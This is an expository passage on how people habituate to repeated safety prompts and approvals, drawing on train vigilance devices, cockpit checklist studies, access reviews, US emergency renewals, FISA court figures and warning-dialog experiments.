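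The driver accelerated after five of the 11 warnings. This was mostly legitimate, since many warnings don't require a train to slow down, but it gives drivers a lot of practice at cancelling the horn and carrying on. The recordings cover only one driver on one day, so they can't show how common the early press is.

Pasquini, Rizzo and Save (2004), in *A methodology for the analysis of SPAD* ("signal passed at danger"), argue for studying such habits in the field as well as in incident databases. They applied this approach to a real incident and found that equipment sometimes plays a quite different role in drivers' work than its designers assumed. The designers of a warning horn would expect the driver to hear it, check the signal and then cancel the horn. An incident database that records only whether the driver cancelled the horn can't show that he did so before checking the signal.

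Experience doesn't always make the response more automatic. Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues, in *Literature review on cognitive impacts of cab warning systems*, cite research in which experienced drivers took considerably longer than others to respond to AWS, possibly because they had learned to check the signal before pressing. This finding, like the American simulator study that found no habituation, suggests that skilled drivers can keep a routine response from becoming entirely automatic.

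### Journeys missing from the files

Accident inquiries leave out the journeys on which a vigilance device worked. TAIC's Middleton report cites a German study of a device with a warning light and a hooter that sounded if the driver missed the light. The hooter sounded most often at around 3 a.m. and in the early afternoon, when people are especially prone to sleep. Many of the drivers who heard it presumably recovered and finished their journeys safely, so no inquiry followed.

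Neither Beresfield nor Middleton can show what share of dangerous lapses the device prevents. Suppose 1,000 drivers doze off, the device rouses 990 of them in time, and one of the other ten has a collision. The inquiry will describe one failure and no successes, just as it would if the device had roused nobody and the other 999 drivers had avoided a collision by luck.

The files also leave out failures. In the year before the Beresfield collision, the train's operator received no reports of drivers passing automatic signals at red. Trains trigger these signals, and no signal box controls them. The investigators suspected that drivers were not reporting such incidents. Without a reliable count of failures or successes, nobody can calculate a failure rate.

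Larger sets of incidents help show how often inattention matters. *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway* (Mok, 2024) cites British research that linked 49% of signals passed at danger to drivers' alertness and attention, and another 4% to drivers who were asleep or incapacitated. If those figures are right, a device that only detects sleep or collapse addresses a small part of the problem. The figures don't show how many of the inattentive drivers had just answered a prompt.

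### Harder prompts and the view of the track

The Beresfield investigators recommended a device that would require specific responses at random, so that drivers couldn't satisfy it with one practised movement. Tranz Rail had already tested a similar device on a locomotive in Wellington. One of several lights came on at random, and the driver had to press the matching button. The company withdrew the system after drivers said it could distract them from signals and speed boards. It also fitted six locomotives with devices whose timing was random or depended on the train's speed, but the feedback varied and the project team reached no conclusion.

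The same disagreement arose in Australia after an operator switched to random intervals of up to 65 seconds. In a confidential 2022 report, published in the ATSB's *Concern regarding a vigilance timing cycle*, someone complained that prompts could appear as often as every 25 seconds on long journeys. Drivers had to look away from the track to check whether the flashing came from the vigilance light or another display, and the complainant feared they would miss signals or people on the line. The operator replied that random timing prevents drivers from responding by "muscle memory".

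Both could be right, but neither offered measurements. An Australian standard gives random intervals of 25 to 45 seconds as an example of existing practice. At an average of 35 seconds, a driver who touched no other control for 12 hours would get more than 1,200 prompts. If each one took her eyes off the track for a second, she would spend about 20 minutes looking away. Random timing should still make it harder to doze between prompts and wake on schedule, which people did in the German chamber experiment with the SIFA. A trial could compare how many signals drivers notice under each kind of timing.

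Railways can reduce the number of prompts by letting ordinary driving actions reset the timer. The Australian list includes moving the throttle or brake, sounding the horn and switching on the wipers. It also counts pressing the vigilance button before a warning, but only once, which limits the kind of early pressing that the Beresfield recorder logged. A busy driver therefore gets few prompts, and most come on monotonous stretches where the driver has little to do. Prompts make sense there, but those stretches are also where the complaint about their frequency arose. Resetting the timer this way can also miss a loss of alertness, because the drivers in the Middleton and Seddon cases both moved the controls at times when they were barely aware of the journey or could not remember it.

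Adding another alarm can also fail because drivers don't use it. New Zealand trains had a device to remind drivers of the last signal they had passed. TAIC's *Recommendation 023/12* reports that few drivers used it, because its alarm sounded for six seconds, could not be cancelled and was easy to confuse with other alarms in the cab.

### Watching the driver's eyes

On 9 November 2016, a tram in Croydon, south London, entered a bend with a 20 km/h limit at 73 km/h and derailed, killing seven people. The magazine Rail Engineer reports that investigators thought the driver had probably lost awareness, possibly in a microsleep. The tram had a safety device that relied on the driver pressing down a controller. According to Mok, the driver kept pressing it after losing awareness, so the device did not stop the tram.

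The operator then fitted a system that uses infrared sensors to track eyelid closures and head movements. If it detects fatigue or distraction, an alarm sounds and the driver's seat vibrates. The drivers' union, ASLEF, called two strikes over the system, citing headaches, dry eyes and blurred vision, but neither took place. London's transport authority said that an independent body had certified the system as safe for continuous use.

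Continuous monitoring doesn't require an attentive driver to answer prompts, and it could react much sooner. Mok estimates, from a design study rather than a trial, that a new monitoring design for trains could detect a sleeping driver in 2 seconds instead of 65. But Young and Steel, in *Fatigue*, found that eye tracking worked poorly in some lighting conditions and in jobs that involve constant head movement. They concluded that no single fatigue detector was yet both reliable and practical.

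Waking a driver may not be enough either. TAIC thought the noise of passing under the bridge probably half-woke the Middleton driver 43 seconds before impact, but he did not brake for another 23 seconds. A seat that vibrated at the same moment might have woken him more fully, or he might have been just as slow to understand where he was.

### Braking without an answer

*Literature Review on Cognitive Impacts of In Cab Warning Systems* (Ahmadi Rad, Hendry and Lefsrud, 2021) recommends that automatic braking depend on whether the train is in danger, not on whether the driver has acknowledged a warning. Positive train control, an American system, works this way. An onboard computer compares the train's position and speed with the limits of its authorization and calculates when it must start braking. The computer warns the driver first, but if she doesn't slow down enough, it stops the train,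 even if she has pressed a button to acknowledge the warning.

The Beresfield investigators believed that a safety net for missed signals would almost certainly have prevented the collision. In their case study, Haworth and colleagues considered such technology infeasible across the whole New South Wales network because of cost and scale, so they recommended improvements to the vigilance device that would reduce the risk of a similar accident without eliminating it.

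People can undermine automatic braking too. McLeod and colleagues developed a set of scenarios, largely from discussions with drivers. In one, a train passes a red signal and the protection system stops it. The driver doesn't notice the system's light, assumes that AWS has malfunctioned, resets the brakes and drives on. Rad and colleagues report that American drivers have complained to researchers about the many audible warnings from positive train control that they must acknowledge. Those warnings could become as routine as the vigilance light, but the driver's response matters less when the train can brake without it.

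Much of New Zealand's network still lacked such protection in August 2024, when a freight train passed signals at caution and at stop and headed towards a maintenance truck on the track. 1News' *Freight train blew past stop signals towards rail truck on tracks* (2026) reports that the driver had been using his phone and missed critical radio calls. The train stopped only when train control reached him by radio, and TAIC's chief investigator said that "the system had no automatic backstop". The driver was awake, and according to the Waikato Herald he was sounding his horn at a passer-by and adjusting his speed as he passed one of the signals. On the locomotive in the Seddon case, sounding the horn would have reset the vigilance timer.

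## Cockpit checklists: crews observed and accidents investigated

Train drivers usually answer a vigilance device alone, but airline pilots work through checklists in pairs, partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. A normal checklist covers the settings that pilots must confirm on every flight before stages such as taxiing, take-off and landing. It resembles a series of renewal prompts, because the crew should not move on until someone has answered each item. But it has no fail-closed default, so the aircraft can usually still take off if the crew forgets the list.

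### Setting the controls, then checking them

*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) compares the two main ways airlines use checklists. With a read-and-do list, one pilot reads an item, and the other sets the control and announces its new position. This suits emergencies, which are too rare for pilots to know every step by heart. But if an interruption makes the crew skip a line, nobody sets that control, and no later step reveals the mistake.

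With a challenge-and-response checklist, the pilots first set the controls from memory, moving across the panels in a fixed order called a flow. One pilot then reads out the most important items, and the other looks at each control and states its position. The pilot reading the list should also look at each control. Because the pilots have already set the controls, the list can work as a second check. Most airlines use this method for most of their normal checklists.

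A checklist works as a second check only if somebody looks at the controls again. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a captain preparing for a flight before dawn. He glances at a panel with six switches and two rotary selectors, sees nothing unusual and calls for the checklist. "Pressurization?" asks the first officer. The captain looks at one selector, which holds the altitude for landing, and replies "Set". He would have given the same answer if he had looked at all eight controls or at none, so a first officer who is reading the card learns very little from the answer.

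A similar oversight killed 121 people in August 2005. A Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its pressurization set to manual, apparently by maintenance staff. The pilots missed the setting during their preparations and again on two checklists. They misinterpreted the warning that followed and passed out from lack of oxygen. The aircraft flew on under autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed.

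Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they had at some time looked at a control in the wrong position, perceived it as correct and answered the checklist accordingly. They had seen it in the right position on so many earlier flights that they saw what they expected.

### Two NASA studies from the jumpseat

After a 1987 crash in which the crew had not set the wing flaps, Wiener testified that he knew of no research on how to design a checklist. The NTSB called for a study of whether some ways of presenting a checklist worked better than others. AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023) traces NASA's checklist research to that recommendation.

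Degani and Wiener observed 42 crews on 72 flights at one American airline. They sat in the jumpseat, a spare cockpit seat, and did not tell the crews exactly what they were studying. Pilots often answered as soon as they heard an item, without checking the control, especially during a busy approach. Some ran several items together and answered them in a batch. At night, some took out the card but recited the list without turning on a light to read it. Some gave all the answers first and looked at the controls afterwards, which suggests they knew their answers had not been real checks.

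The researchers did not count these habits, so their study can't show how common they were. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, supplied numbers. Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights at three airlines and recorded every departure from written procedures, however small. He noted 899 deviations, or about 15 per flight. Of these, 391 were lapses in monitoring, such as a late or missing callout, and 314 were in operating the aircraft. The other 194 involved checklists:

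| Checklist deviation | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Used the list to set controls instead of checking them | 48 | 1 |
| Answered without looking, before looking, or wrongly | 43 | 7 |
| Left out an item or gave an incomplete or incorrect answer | 42 | 6 |
| Started the list at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Recited the list from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Did not call for the list | 13 | 10 |
| **Total** | **194** | **28** |

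Across all three categories, someone corrected 161 of the 899 deviations, or 18%. The pilots caught 129 (14% of all deviations), air traffic controllers caught 17, and Berman caught 11.

These figures are low partly because many of the deviations were minor. The most common was a late or missing call that the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, which a chime announces anyway. Pilots set up an aircraft system incorrectly 62 times, and someone corrected 32 of these mistakes (52%), which is a better indication of how well crews catch important mistakes. Checklists did not cover all the settings involved, but crews missed some of the mistakes during both the initial flow and the checklist.

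A second pilot also helps less if she is reluctant to correct the first. Monitoring captains corrected 28% of the flying first officer's deviations, while monitoring first officers corrected 12% of the flying captain's. Berman could not tell whether the first officers had failed to notice the other deviations or had noticed and kept quiet.

The study offers mixed evidence on whether repetition causes the problem. Dismukes and Berman suggest that practised answers become automatic and that careful habits erode because failing to look rarely has consequences. If so, pilots should get worse with experience, but pilots in their first year in their rank and aircraft type made about as many deviations as more experienced ones. However, the airlines hired only experienced pilots, so even the newcomers may have brought old habits with them. Crews on their first flight together averaged 22.4 deviations,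 compared with 14.2 for other crews. This difference, though only marginally significant, suggests that working with a familiar colleague may help more than it encourages complacency.

Berman used the direction of pilots' heads to judge whether they were looking at a control, so he could have missed a sideways glance or counted a blank stare as a check. The crews also knew he was there, and some had received letters explaining the study, so they may have been more careful than usual.

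### Take-offs without flaps

In August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 crashed shortly after leaving Detroit because its crew had not extended the wing flaps and slats, which provide extra lift at low speed. Northwest pilots usually completed the taxi checklist within a minute or two of starting to move, but this crew was busy then with new weather information and runway data. By the time they had finished, they had passed the part of the airport that would normally have reminded them to start the list. The captain never called for it, and the first officer did not ask whether he was ready for it, although the airline's procedures required him to. Clearer wording on the card would have made little difference, because the crew did not begin the list.

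The crew of Delta flight 1141 did read the flaps item on their checklist, but they still missed the error. Before take-off from Dallas-Fort Worth in August 1988, the second officer called "flaps" and the first officer answered "fifteen fifteen green light". That was the right reply for flaps and slats in the take-off position, but neither was extended. According to Degani and Wiener, the voice recording showed less than a second between the call and the answer, which left little time to look at anything. The short gap is strong evidence that the first officer answered automatically, though he may have glanced at the controls and seen what he expected.

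The Delta crew were also in a hurry. They had thought they were fourth in line for take-off, but the controller cleared them onto the runway within 15 seconds of their starting the last engine. The flaps were among the few items left on the checklist.

In August 2008, Spanair flight 5022 crashed on take-off from Madrid, again with its flaps unset. In all three accidents, the alarm that should have warned the crew did not sound. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) examined 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators blamed primarily on crew error. In five of them, the crew had forgotten a critical task and then failed to catch the omission with the checklist.

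### The missing control checks at Bedford

Pilots can say "set" without looking, but some checks require them to do something that a flight recorder can detect. Before take-off, they should move the surfaces that steer the aircraft (the elevator, ailerons and rudder) as far as they will go in each direction. This would reveal an engaged gust lock, which holds the surfaces still so that wind can't damage them while the aircraft is parked.

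On 31 May 2014, the crew of a Gulfstream business jet tried to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, without releasing the gust lock or checking the controls. The jet ran off the end of the runway, and all seven people aboard died. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) reports that the two pilots had not completed the control check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs in the aircraft.

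A check counted as complete only if all three types of surface moved fully in both directions at some point before take-off, according to AIN's *NTSB Docket on Bedford Accident Details Crew Actions* (2015), so the 98% may include some partial checks. Even so, the data rule out a single lapse of memory. Nothing had gone wrong on the earlier flights that would have made the crew change the habit.

The NTSB then asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out how common the omission was. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) analyses 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews made only a partial check on 22,458 flights (15.6%) and no valid check on 2,923 (2.0%). The Bedford crew were therefore exceptional, but incomplete checks were common in the sample.

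The true figure for business aviation may be higher, because only about 1% of operators had a programme for analysing flight data, and those operators may have been more careful than the rest. But a partial check can range from one surface not quite reaching its limit to most surfaces not moving fully, so the 15.6% probably includes both minor and serious omissions.

Publicity about the crash, which killed seven people, had only a modest effect on other crews, and that effect partly faded. The share of flights with no valid check averaged 2.80% before the accident and 1.47% afterwards, but had risen to 2.03% by December 2015. The share with partial checks did not change significantly. In the last three months of 2015, after the NTSB had published its final report, 17.58% of flights still lacked a complete check, almost exactly the average for the preceding period.

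### Better answers and shorter lists

Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots answer with what they see, such as a speed or fuel quantity, instead of "checked" or "set". One pilot reported that his crew had left landing speeds on their instruments and answered "checked and set" before take-off. Reading out the speeds might have exposed the mistake. But the Delta first officer stated a value that was wrong. A pilot can recite "fifteen" as easily as "set" if it is nearly always the correct answer, so stating a value should help more when the value changes from flight to flight.

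Dismukes and Berman also recommend splitting up items that cover several controls. One airline they observed had a pressurization item that required pilots to check four switches and two readings but answer only "Checked". During the study, the airline changed the item to "Bleeds and Packs" (the cabin's air supply and air conditioning), with the answer "On and Auto". Dismukes and Berman thought this still did not direct pilots to everything they should check. They suggested using two items, one of which could require the pilot to read out the pressure difference, but acknowledged that a longer list gives pilots more items to miss.

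Touching or pointing at a control may help the pilot look at the right place. Some airlines have one pilot point at a newly entered altitude while the other confirms it aloud. Degani and Wiener also recommend touching controls during checklists, but they did not compare error rates with and without touching.

They also recommend short lists with the most critical items first, because an interruption becomes more likely as time passes. With that order, the Delta crew would have checked the flaps well before reaching the runway. An early check can become out of date if the runway or weather changes, so the researchers recommend repeating a few critical items just before take-off. Repeating more would lengthen the list, and crews are more likely to rush or skip a long one.

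Short lists bring a different risk, because pilots can memorise them. Among airlines flying the Boeing 757, one required 50 checks between starting the engines and take-off, and another only 13. Two of the six 757 crews that Degani observed did not touch the card for any of the airborne checklists on one short flight. He and Wiener thought the crews were tempted to rely on memory because the list was short.

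Interruptions are hard to handle with a paper list, because nothing on the card shows where the crew stopped. Some airlines require pilots to call "hold" and name the item, but most of the pilots interviewed said they rarely did. One airline makes crews start again from the beginning, which is practical only if the list is short. Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots pause before turning to the interruption and decide when and where to resume.

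All these recommendations rest mainly on observation, incident reports and general psychology. Dismukes and Berman noted in 2010 that few studies had tested the assumptions behind checklist design. The NTSB also relied on expert judgement when it called for crews to use the challenge-and-response method. It based that recommendation on the Bedford accident, in which the pilots did not discuss checklists at all.

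### Electronic lists and independent warnings

Electronic checklists have more experimental support. Degani and Wiener describe a 1980 experiment in which Rouse and Rouse compared paper with a computer display that dimmed each item once the pilot completed it. People using the display made fewer mistakes and finished sooner. In 1982, Rouse, Rouse and Hammer used a flight simulator to test a checklist that sensed the aircraft's state. It also reduced errors but took longer than paper, which the researchers blamed on the keyboard and a lack of training.

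Marking completed items may account for much of the benefit. Swain and Guttman, who studied nuclear power plants, estimated the chance of error per item at 1 in 100 when people can't tick items off and 3 in 1,000 when they can. If errors were independent, someone using a 30-item list would make at least one error about 26% of the time without ticks and 9% with them. But a tick shows only that a person claims to have done something, while a sensor can show that the flaps are still retracted even if the pilot has just said "fifteen".

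Dismukes and Berman describe electronic checklists that sense which items are set and show those in green and the rest in white, so the crew can go straight to the unfinished ones. The next generation would also alert a crew that had forgotten a whole checklist, as the Northwest crew did. Only one of the 60 observed flights had an electronic checklist, so the researchers could not test whether such checklists improve performance in airline service. They also warned that pilots might be less careful when first setting the controls if they expected the computer to find their mistakes.

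Sensors also can't help if the crew doesn't see the messages they trigger. Degani and Wiener describe an incident in which a pilot cleared the computer's messages during a test before starting the engines, believing that any that still applied would reappear automatically. The crew took off with two doors open and found out only when the control tower relayed someone's report of an open hatch.

A take-off warning doesn't depend on anyone reading the checklist. It sounds when the pilots apply power with a critical control in the wrong position. It failed in the Northwest, Delta and Spanair accidents, but Dismukes and Berman also cite many reports of pilots who abandoned a take-off because the warning sounded. One such crew had missed the taxi checklist after a merger changed the airline's procedures, and a voice calling "flaps/slats" alerted them as they applied power. The accidents and these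 voluntary reports are not enough to estimate how often the warning works.

The Bedford jet's gust lock, when engaged, should have kept the throttle levers from moving more than 6 degrees, too little for the aircraft to gather much speed. When investigators tested nine similar jets, the levers moved three to four times that far. Gulfstream had relied on a review of engineering drawings, without a functional test, to show that the design met the rules. Based on calculations of the aircraft's performance, the NTSB concluded that a lock working as intended would most likely have prevented the accident. That conclusion doesn't depend on the pilots having better habits.

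### Imperfect checks in a very safe industry

Airlines in developed countries operate extremely safely, and crews use checklists correctly most of the time. Dismukes and Berman recorded an average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight. At one airline they observed, the checklists for a flight contained 197 challenges and responses, so that average would mean about 1.6 deviations per 100. A pilot can get each challenge or response wrong in several ways, so they put the error rate per opportunity for error at well below 1%.

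Crews also caught mistakes with their checklists. On one flight, the captain had not tuned his navigation radio for the landing, and the crew discovered this when they reached that item on the approach checklist.

A check that often fails can still be valuable as one of several safeguards. Suppose pilots set a critical control wrongly on 1 flight in 1,000, the checklist catches half of those mistakes, and a separate warning catches 99% of the rest. The mistake would then go undetected on 1 flight in 200,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 without the checklist. This assumes that the checklist's failures are unrelated to the warning's.

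No one can tell from the industry's safety record how much checklists help, because autopilots, air traffic controllers and alarms also prevent accidents. Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 flights and found that 460 (89%) had no discernible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. Another 44 led to a problem the crew needed to correct, such as the wrong speed or an incorrectly set system. Checklist use could therefore decline for years without causing an accident.

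## Institutional records of permissions renewed by signature

Pilots go through their checklists on every flight, but some permissions need a signature for renewal only once a quarter or once a year. If repetition wears down attention, these longer gaps should help. They would do little for a signer who lacks the time to examine the permission, a reason to refuse it or the power to end it.

### Access reviews

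Employees collect computer permissions as they change roles and join projects, and they seldom ask to have the old ones removed. Many organisations therefore hold periodic access reviews, in which a manager goes through a list of each employee's permissions and confirms or withdraws each one.

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed IT professionals about access reviews for *To Authorize or Not Authorize*. The difficulties they identified included the scale, technical complexity and frequency of the reviews, human error, and exceptional cases. They concluded that a reviewer needs to know about the user, her job, her access rights and the history of the access policy. A list of account names and permission codes provides little of this information.

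Infrequent reviews can lose their benefit when each one covers many permissions. Suppose a manager has 20 staff with 50 permissions each. Checking all 1,000 permissions at 30 seconds apiece would take more than eight hours, while approving the whole list with one button would take a second. Quarterly reviews are three months apart, but each one involves as many decisions as a programmer's day of permission prompts.

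The manager may also have more reason to approve than to refuse. Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *Guiding Decisions on Authorization Policies*, observe that people who decide on permissions are put on the spot, and lean towards business or security interests depending on their perspective and circumstances. A manager who withdraws a permission by mistake will probably hear the same day from someone who can't work, but she may never hear about a needless permission she leaves in place.

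Jaferian and colleagues designed an interface called AuthzMap to give reviewers the missing context, and compared it with two existing designs. *Improving Access Review with AuthzMap*, a summary from the researchers' laboratory, LERSSE, reports that AuthzMap made reviews more efficient in most of the scenarios tested. The interface may reduce the effort a proper check takes, but people can also finish sooner by looking at less, so studies need to measure how many inappropriate permissions reviewers catch as well as how fast they work.

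Personnel records could be used, with fairly little effort, to measure how often managers catch permissions that should be withdrawn. When someone moves from payroll to sales, she should normally lose her access to the payroll system. If the next review included 200 of these leftover permissions and managers withdrew 30, their catch rate would be 15%, regardless of what share of the full list they approved. Someone would have to exclude exceptions, such as an employee who is still training her successor.

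### Emergencies renewed every year

Governments renew much larger powers by signature. In the early 1970s, a US Senate committee set out to study the only national emergency known to be in force, which President Truman had declared in 1950. The committee found four, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). Congress responded in 1976 with the National Emergencies Act, under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

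The renewal matters a great deal because an emergency declaration gives the president access to powers in 137 legal provisions, on subjects from military deployment to agriculture (Goitein 2025, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*).

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026. According to the listed dates, presidents had declared or renewed 47 of them within the previous year. Half of the 47 were more than 11 years old, and 12 were at least 20 years old. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979 in response to the Iran hostage crisis, which ended more than 40 years ago.

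The same office handles every renewal, so it handles them more often than it might seem. Of the 47 emergencies, 44 were renewed, an average of almost one a week, and some renewals came in batches. On March 24, 2026, the president issued notices continuing four emergencies, concerning South Sudan, cyberattacks, Russia and trade deficits.

The published reasons for renewing a national emergency can be very short. *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the explanation in that September's notice that "the terrorist threat continues". *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that President Trump extended his 2025 energy emergency in January 2026 without additional explanation. Outsiders cannot tell from a brief notice whether a long internal review preceded it.

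Presidents have ended some emergencies, including those concerning Côte d'Ivoire in 2016, Burundi in 2021 and Zimbabwe in 2024, the last of which had lasted 21 years. These decisions suggest that not every renewal is automatic. Some endings changed little, though. When an emergency protecting Russian property connected with a uranium deal expired in 2013, a newer declaration already covered the same property.

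Many of the long-running emergencies are better explained by a change in what the signature means. Most rest on a 1977 law that lets presidents impose economic sanctions once they have declared an emergency. Goitein writes that presidents have treated this law as a general sanctions power from the start, and that Congress has largely accepted this. A president who renews the Iran emergency may have thought hard about whether to keep the sanctions. His signature is then good evidence that he wants the powers, but not that he has considered whether an emergency still exists. He also has an obvious reason to sign, because he is extending his own authority.

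The annual deadline does seem to solve the problem of forgotten emergencies that the Senate committee found. The Brennan Center found no sign that any president had ever continued or terminated the 2009 swine flu emergency, so under the Act it should have lapsed. But an expired legal power stops only if officials stop using it or a court makes them, whereas a train's brakes come on automatically when the driver misses a prompt. In 2018, the renewal notice for another Iran emergency came two months late, and the Brennan Center says the emergency "technically lapsed" in between. It has remained on the books since and was last renewed in March 2026.

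### The reviews that Congress skips

The Act also gave Congress a regular check. Every six months that an emergency continues, each house "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending it, according to the text on govinfo. With 47 emergencies, that would mean 94 such occasions a year in each house.

Congress does not routinely hold the six-month reviews of national emergencies that the National Emergencies Act requires. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations reviewed the original Iran emergency in two consecutive six-month periods around 1980 and wrote to the president that ending it was not warranted. The committee's chairman had earlier led the inquiry that produced the Act. The Congressional Research Service could find no public record of Congress or its committees meeting again to discuss ending an emergency until the Congress of 2005–2006, when a member introduced a resolution. By February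 2025, members had submitted 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and one had become law, ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023.

Habituation can't explain this, because nobody repeated the reviews often enough to get used to them. Congress's lack of power is a more plausible cause. Congress originally gave itself the right to end an emergency by a majority vote in each house, without the president's signature, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional. A president can now veto a resolution ending an emergency, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house. In 2019, both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution and the override failed. Members who expect that outcome have little reason to spend time on a review.

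The defaults also differ, since an emergency ends if the president does nothing but continues if Congress does nothing. This probably helps explain why the president signs a renewal nearly every year while Congress seldom meets to review the emergency, although the president also gains more from signing than Congress does from meeting.

The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* describes a bill that would reverse the default for Congress by ending an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. The president would also have to report the specific circumstances that required the emergency. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it. Under the bill, the decision to renew would belong to Congress, which does not hold the emergency powers. Congress might still not examine each case, since it could extend dozens of emergencies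 in a single vote.

### Surveillance applications changed before approval

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may carry out electronic surveillance and physical searches to gather foreign intelligence. Its orders expire, so the government must reapply to continue. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported to Congress that in 2025 the government filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance. The court approved surveillance in all of them and modified only eight of the orders, about 3%.

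Review looks quite different at an earlier stage. The court's rules require the government to submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. The court may then raise questions or concerns, and the government can revise or withdraw the application before filing a final version. A 2015 law requires the courts' administrators to publish the numbers granted, modified and denied, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. These figures cover proposed applications and include changes made during review.

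| Outcome of proposed applications, 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |
| **Total** | **257** | **100%** |

The court therefore changed or refused 100 of 257 proposals (39%) in the same year that it approved every final request for electronic surveillance. The two figures are consistent because the final count leaves out proposals that the government had withdrawn and includes those it had already revised as ordinary approvals. An early look at the whole proposal can remove problems that would otherwise lead to refusals later, as it can when Claude Code users review a plan before the agent starts work.

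Revisions are also better evidence than approvals that a judge examined an application. A judge could sign an order without reading it, but it is hard to object to part of an application without reading at least that part. The government may also draft more carefully if it expects questions, which would improve applications without the improvement showing in the figures.

The numbers still don't measure how often the court catches flawed applications. They don't show whether a modification narrowed the surveillance substantially or made a small correction, or how many of the 157 unchanged proposals the court should have altered. The judges also depend largely on the government's account of the facts, so a misleading application may look as sound as an honest one. The most important gap for studying renewals is that the Justice Department's figures don't separate them from first applications.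 If the court changed half of the first applications and hardly any of the renewals, the overall rate could still be 39%.

### Denials signed in 1.2 seconds

None of these records shows how long each decision took. A case from American health insurance does, although it concerns denied claims rather than renewed permissions. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged claims where the treatment did not match the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it, and the doctors signed the denials in batches.

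At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes each. An average of 1.2 seconds is too short for anyone to examine a typical claim, let alone a patient's file, although doctors may have read a few claims properly.

Cigna disputed ProPublica's account, saying that the process was meant to speed up payment for common, relatively inexpensive services and that it denied nobody care because it took place after treatment. That timing limits the harm a wrong denial could do, though the patient might still be left with the bill. Cigna's response doesn't explain what a doctor could have judged in a second. Many of the denials may have been correct under the policy, but if so, the software's rule produced the correct result and the doctor's signature added very little.

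### What the records should contain

The time a manager takes to approve a permission is most useful for showing that she did not examine it. An organisation can estimate how long it takes to read a file and then count the approvals that took less. A long time is much weaker evidence that she did examine it, because she may have left the form open while she answered email. The software should also record when she opened each item, since a single time for a batch would not show which permissions she had looked at.

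An auditor can learn little from counts of refusals and changes unless they start from what people first asked for. In an access review, the counts would include permissions that a manager narrowed, such as from editing a customer database to only reading it, and requests that an employee dropped after the manager questioned them. First requests and renewals need separate totals so that the auditor can see whether managers scrutinize a permission less once someone has approved it.

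The records also have to show whether a manager refused a permission or just didn't respond. Suppose a company withdraws every permission that nobody confirms, and a manager is on holiday during the review. Her team might lose 50 permissions that nobody reviewed, and a report that counted those as refusals would make her look unusually strict. If the company instead keeps unconfirmed permissions in force, her absence would look like 50 approvals.

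## Trials of prompts designed to resist reflexive approval

Records can show that a manager approved a permission in one second, but they don't ensure that she reads the next one. Designers have tried to prevent reflexive approval by changing the prompt so that people can't answer it automatically, blocking risky actions outright, mixing in test cases, and adding a second approver. Many of the trials don't report how often people refused legitimate requests, so catching more bad requests may only mean that people refused more requests of every kind.

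### Making people wait, drag or type

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, had 872 people repeatedly dismiss the same dialog box. A status line in the box counted the dismissals, and at first only "yes" worked. After 150 seconds in most groups, the "no" button started working and the status line changed to an instruction to press it and finish early. With an ordinary dialog, only 14% pressed "no" the first time they could, and printing the status line in yellow on black raised that only to 15%.

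People did much better with designs that briefly disabled the "yes" button. When a moving highlight led to the status line and people had to wait, 59% responded at once, compared with 58% when they had to drag the mouse across the text and 74% when they had to retype it. When the highlight was combined with dragging, only 44% responded at once, possibly because the clutter made the text harder to read.

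One group saw the ordinary dialog only 22 times before its text changed, far fewer than the main group, and 13% responded at once. Attention had apparently reached its lowest level by then, as habituation theory would predict. To find out how attention declined, the same team ran a second experiment, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), in which some people saw the dialog only a few times before the text changed. As exposure increased, the share who responded fell to a third of its initial level with the ordinary dialog but did not fall with dialogs that required dragging or retyping.

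*Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) repeated part of this experiment with the original software. The table shows the share of people who pressed "no" at the first opportunity, calculated from each study's counts.

| Dialogs dismissed before the change | Ordinary, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Dragging, 2014 | Dragging, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
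| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

Dragging helped in both studies, but in the replication its effect faded with repetition. Even so, people who had to drag started ahead of those who saw the ordinary dialog and stayed 22 to 27 percentage points ahead. The replication did not include retyping.

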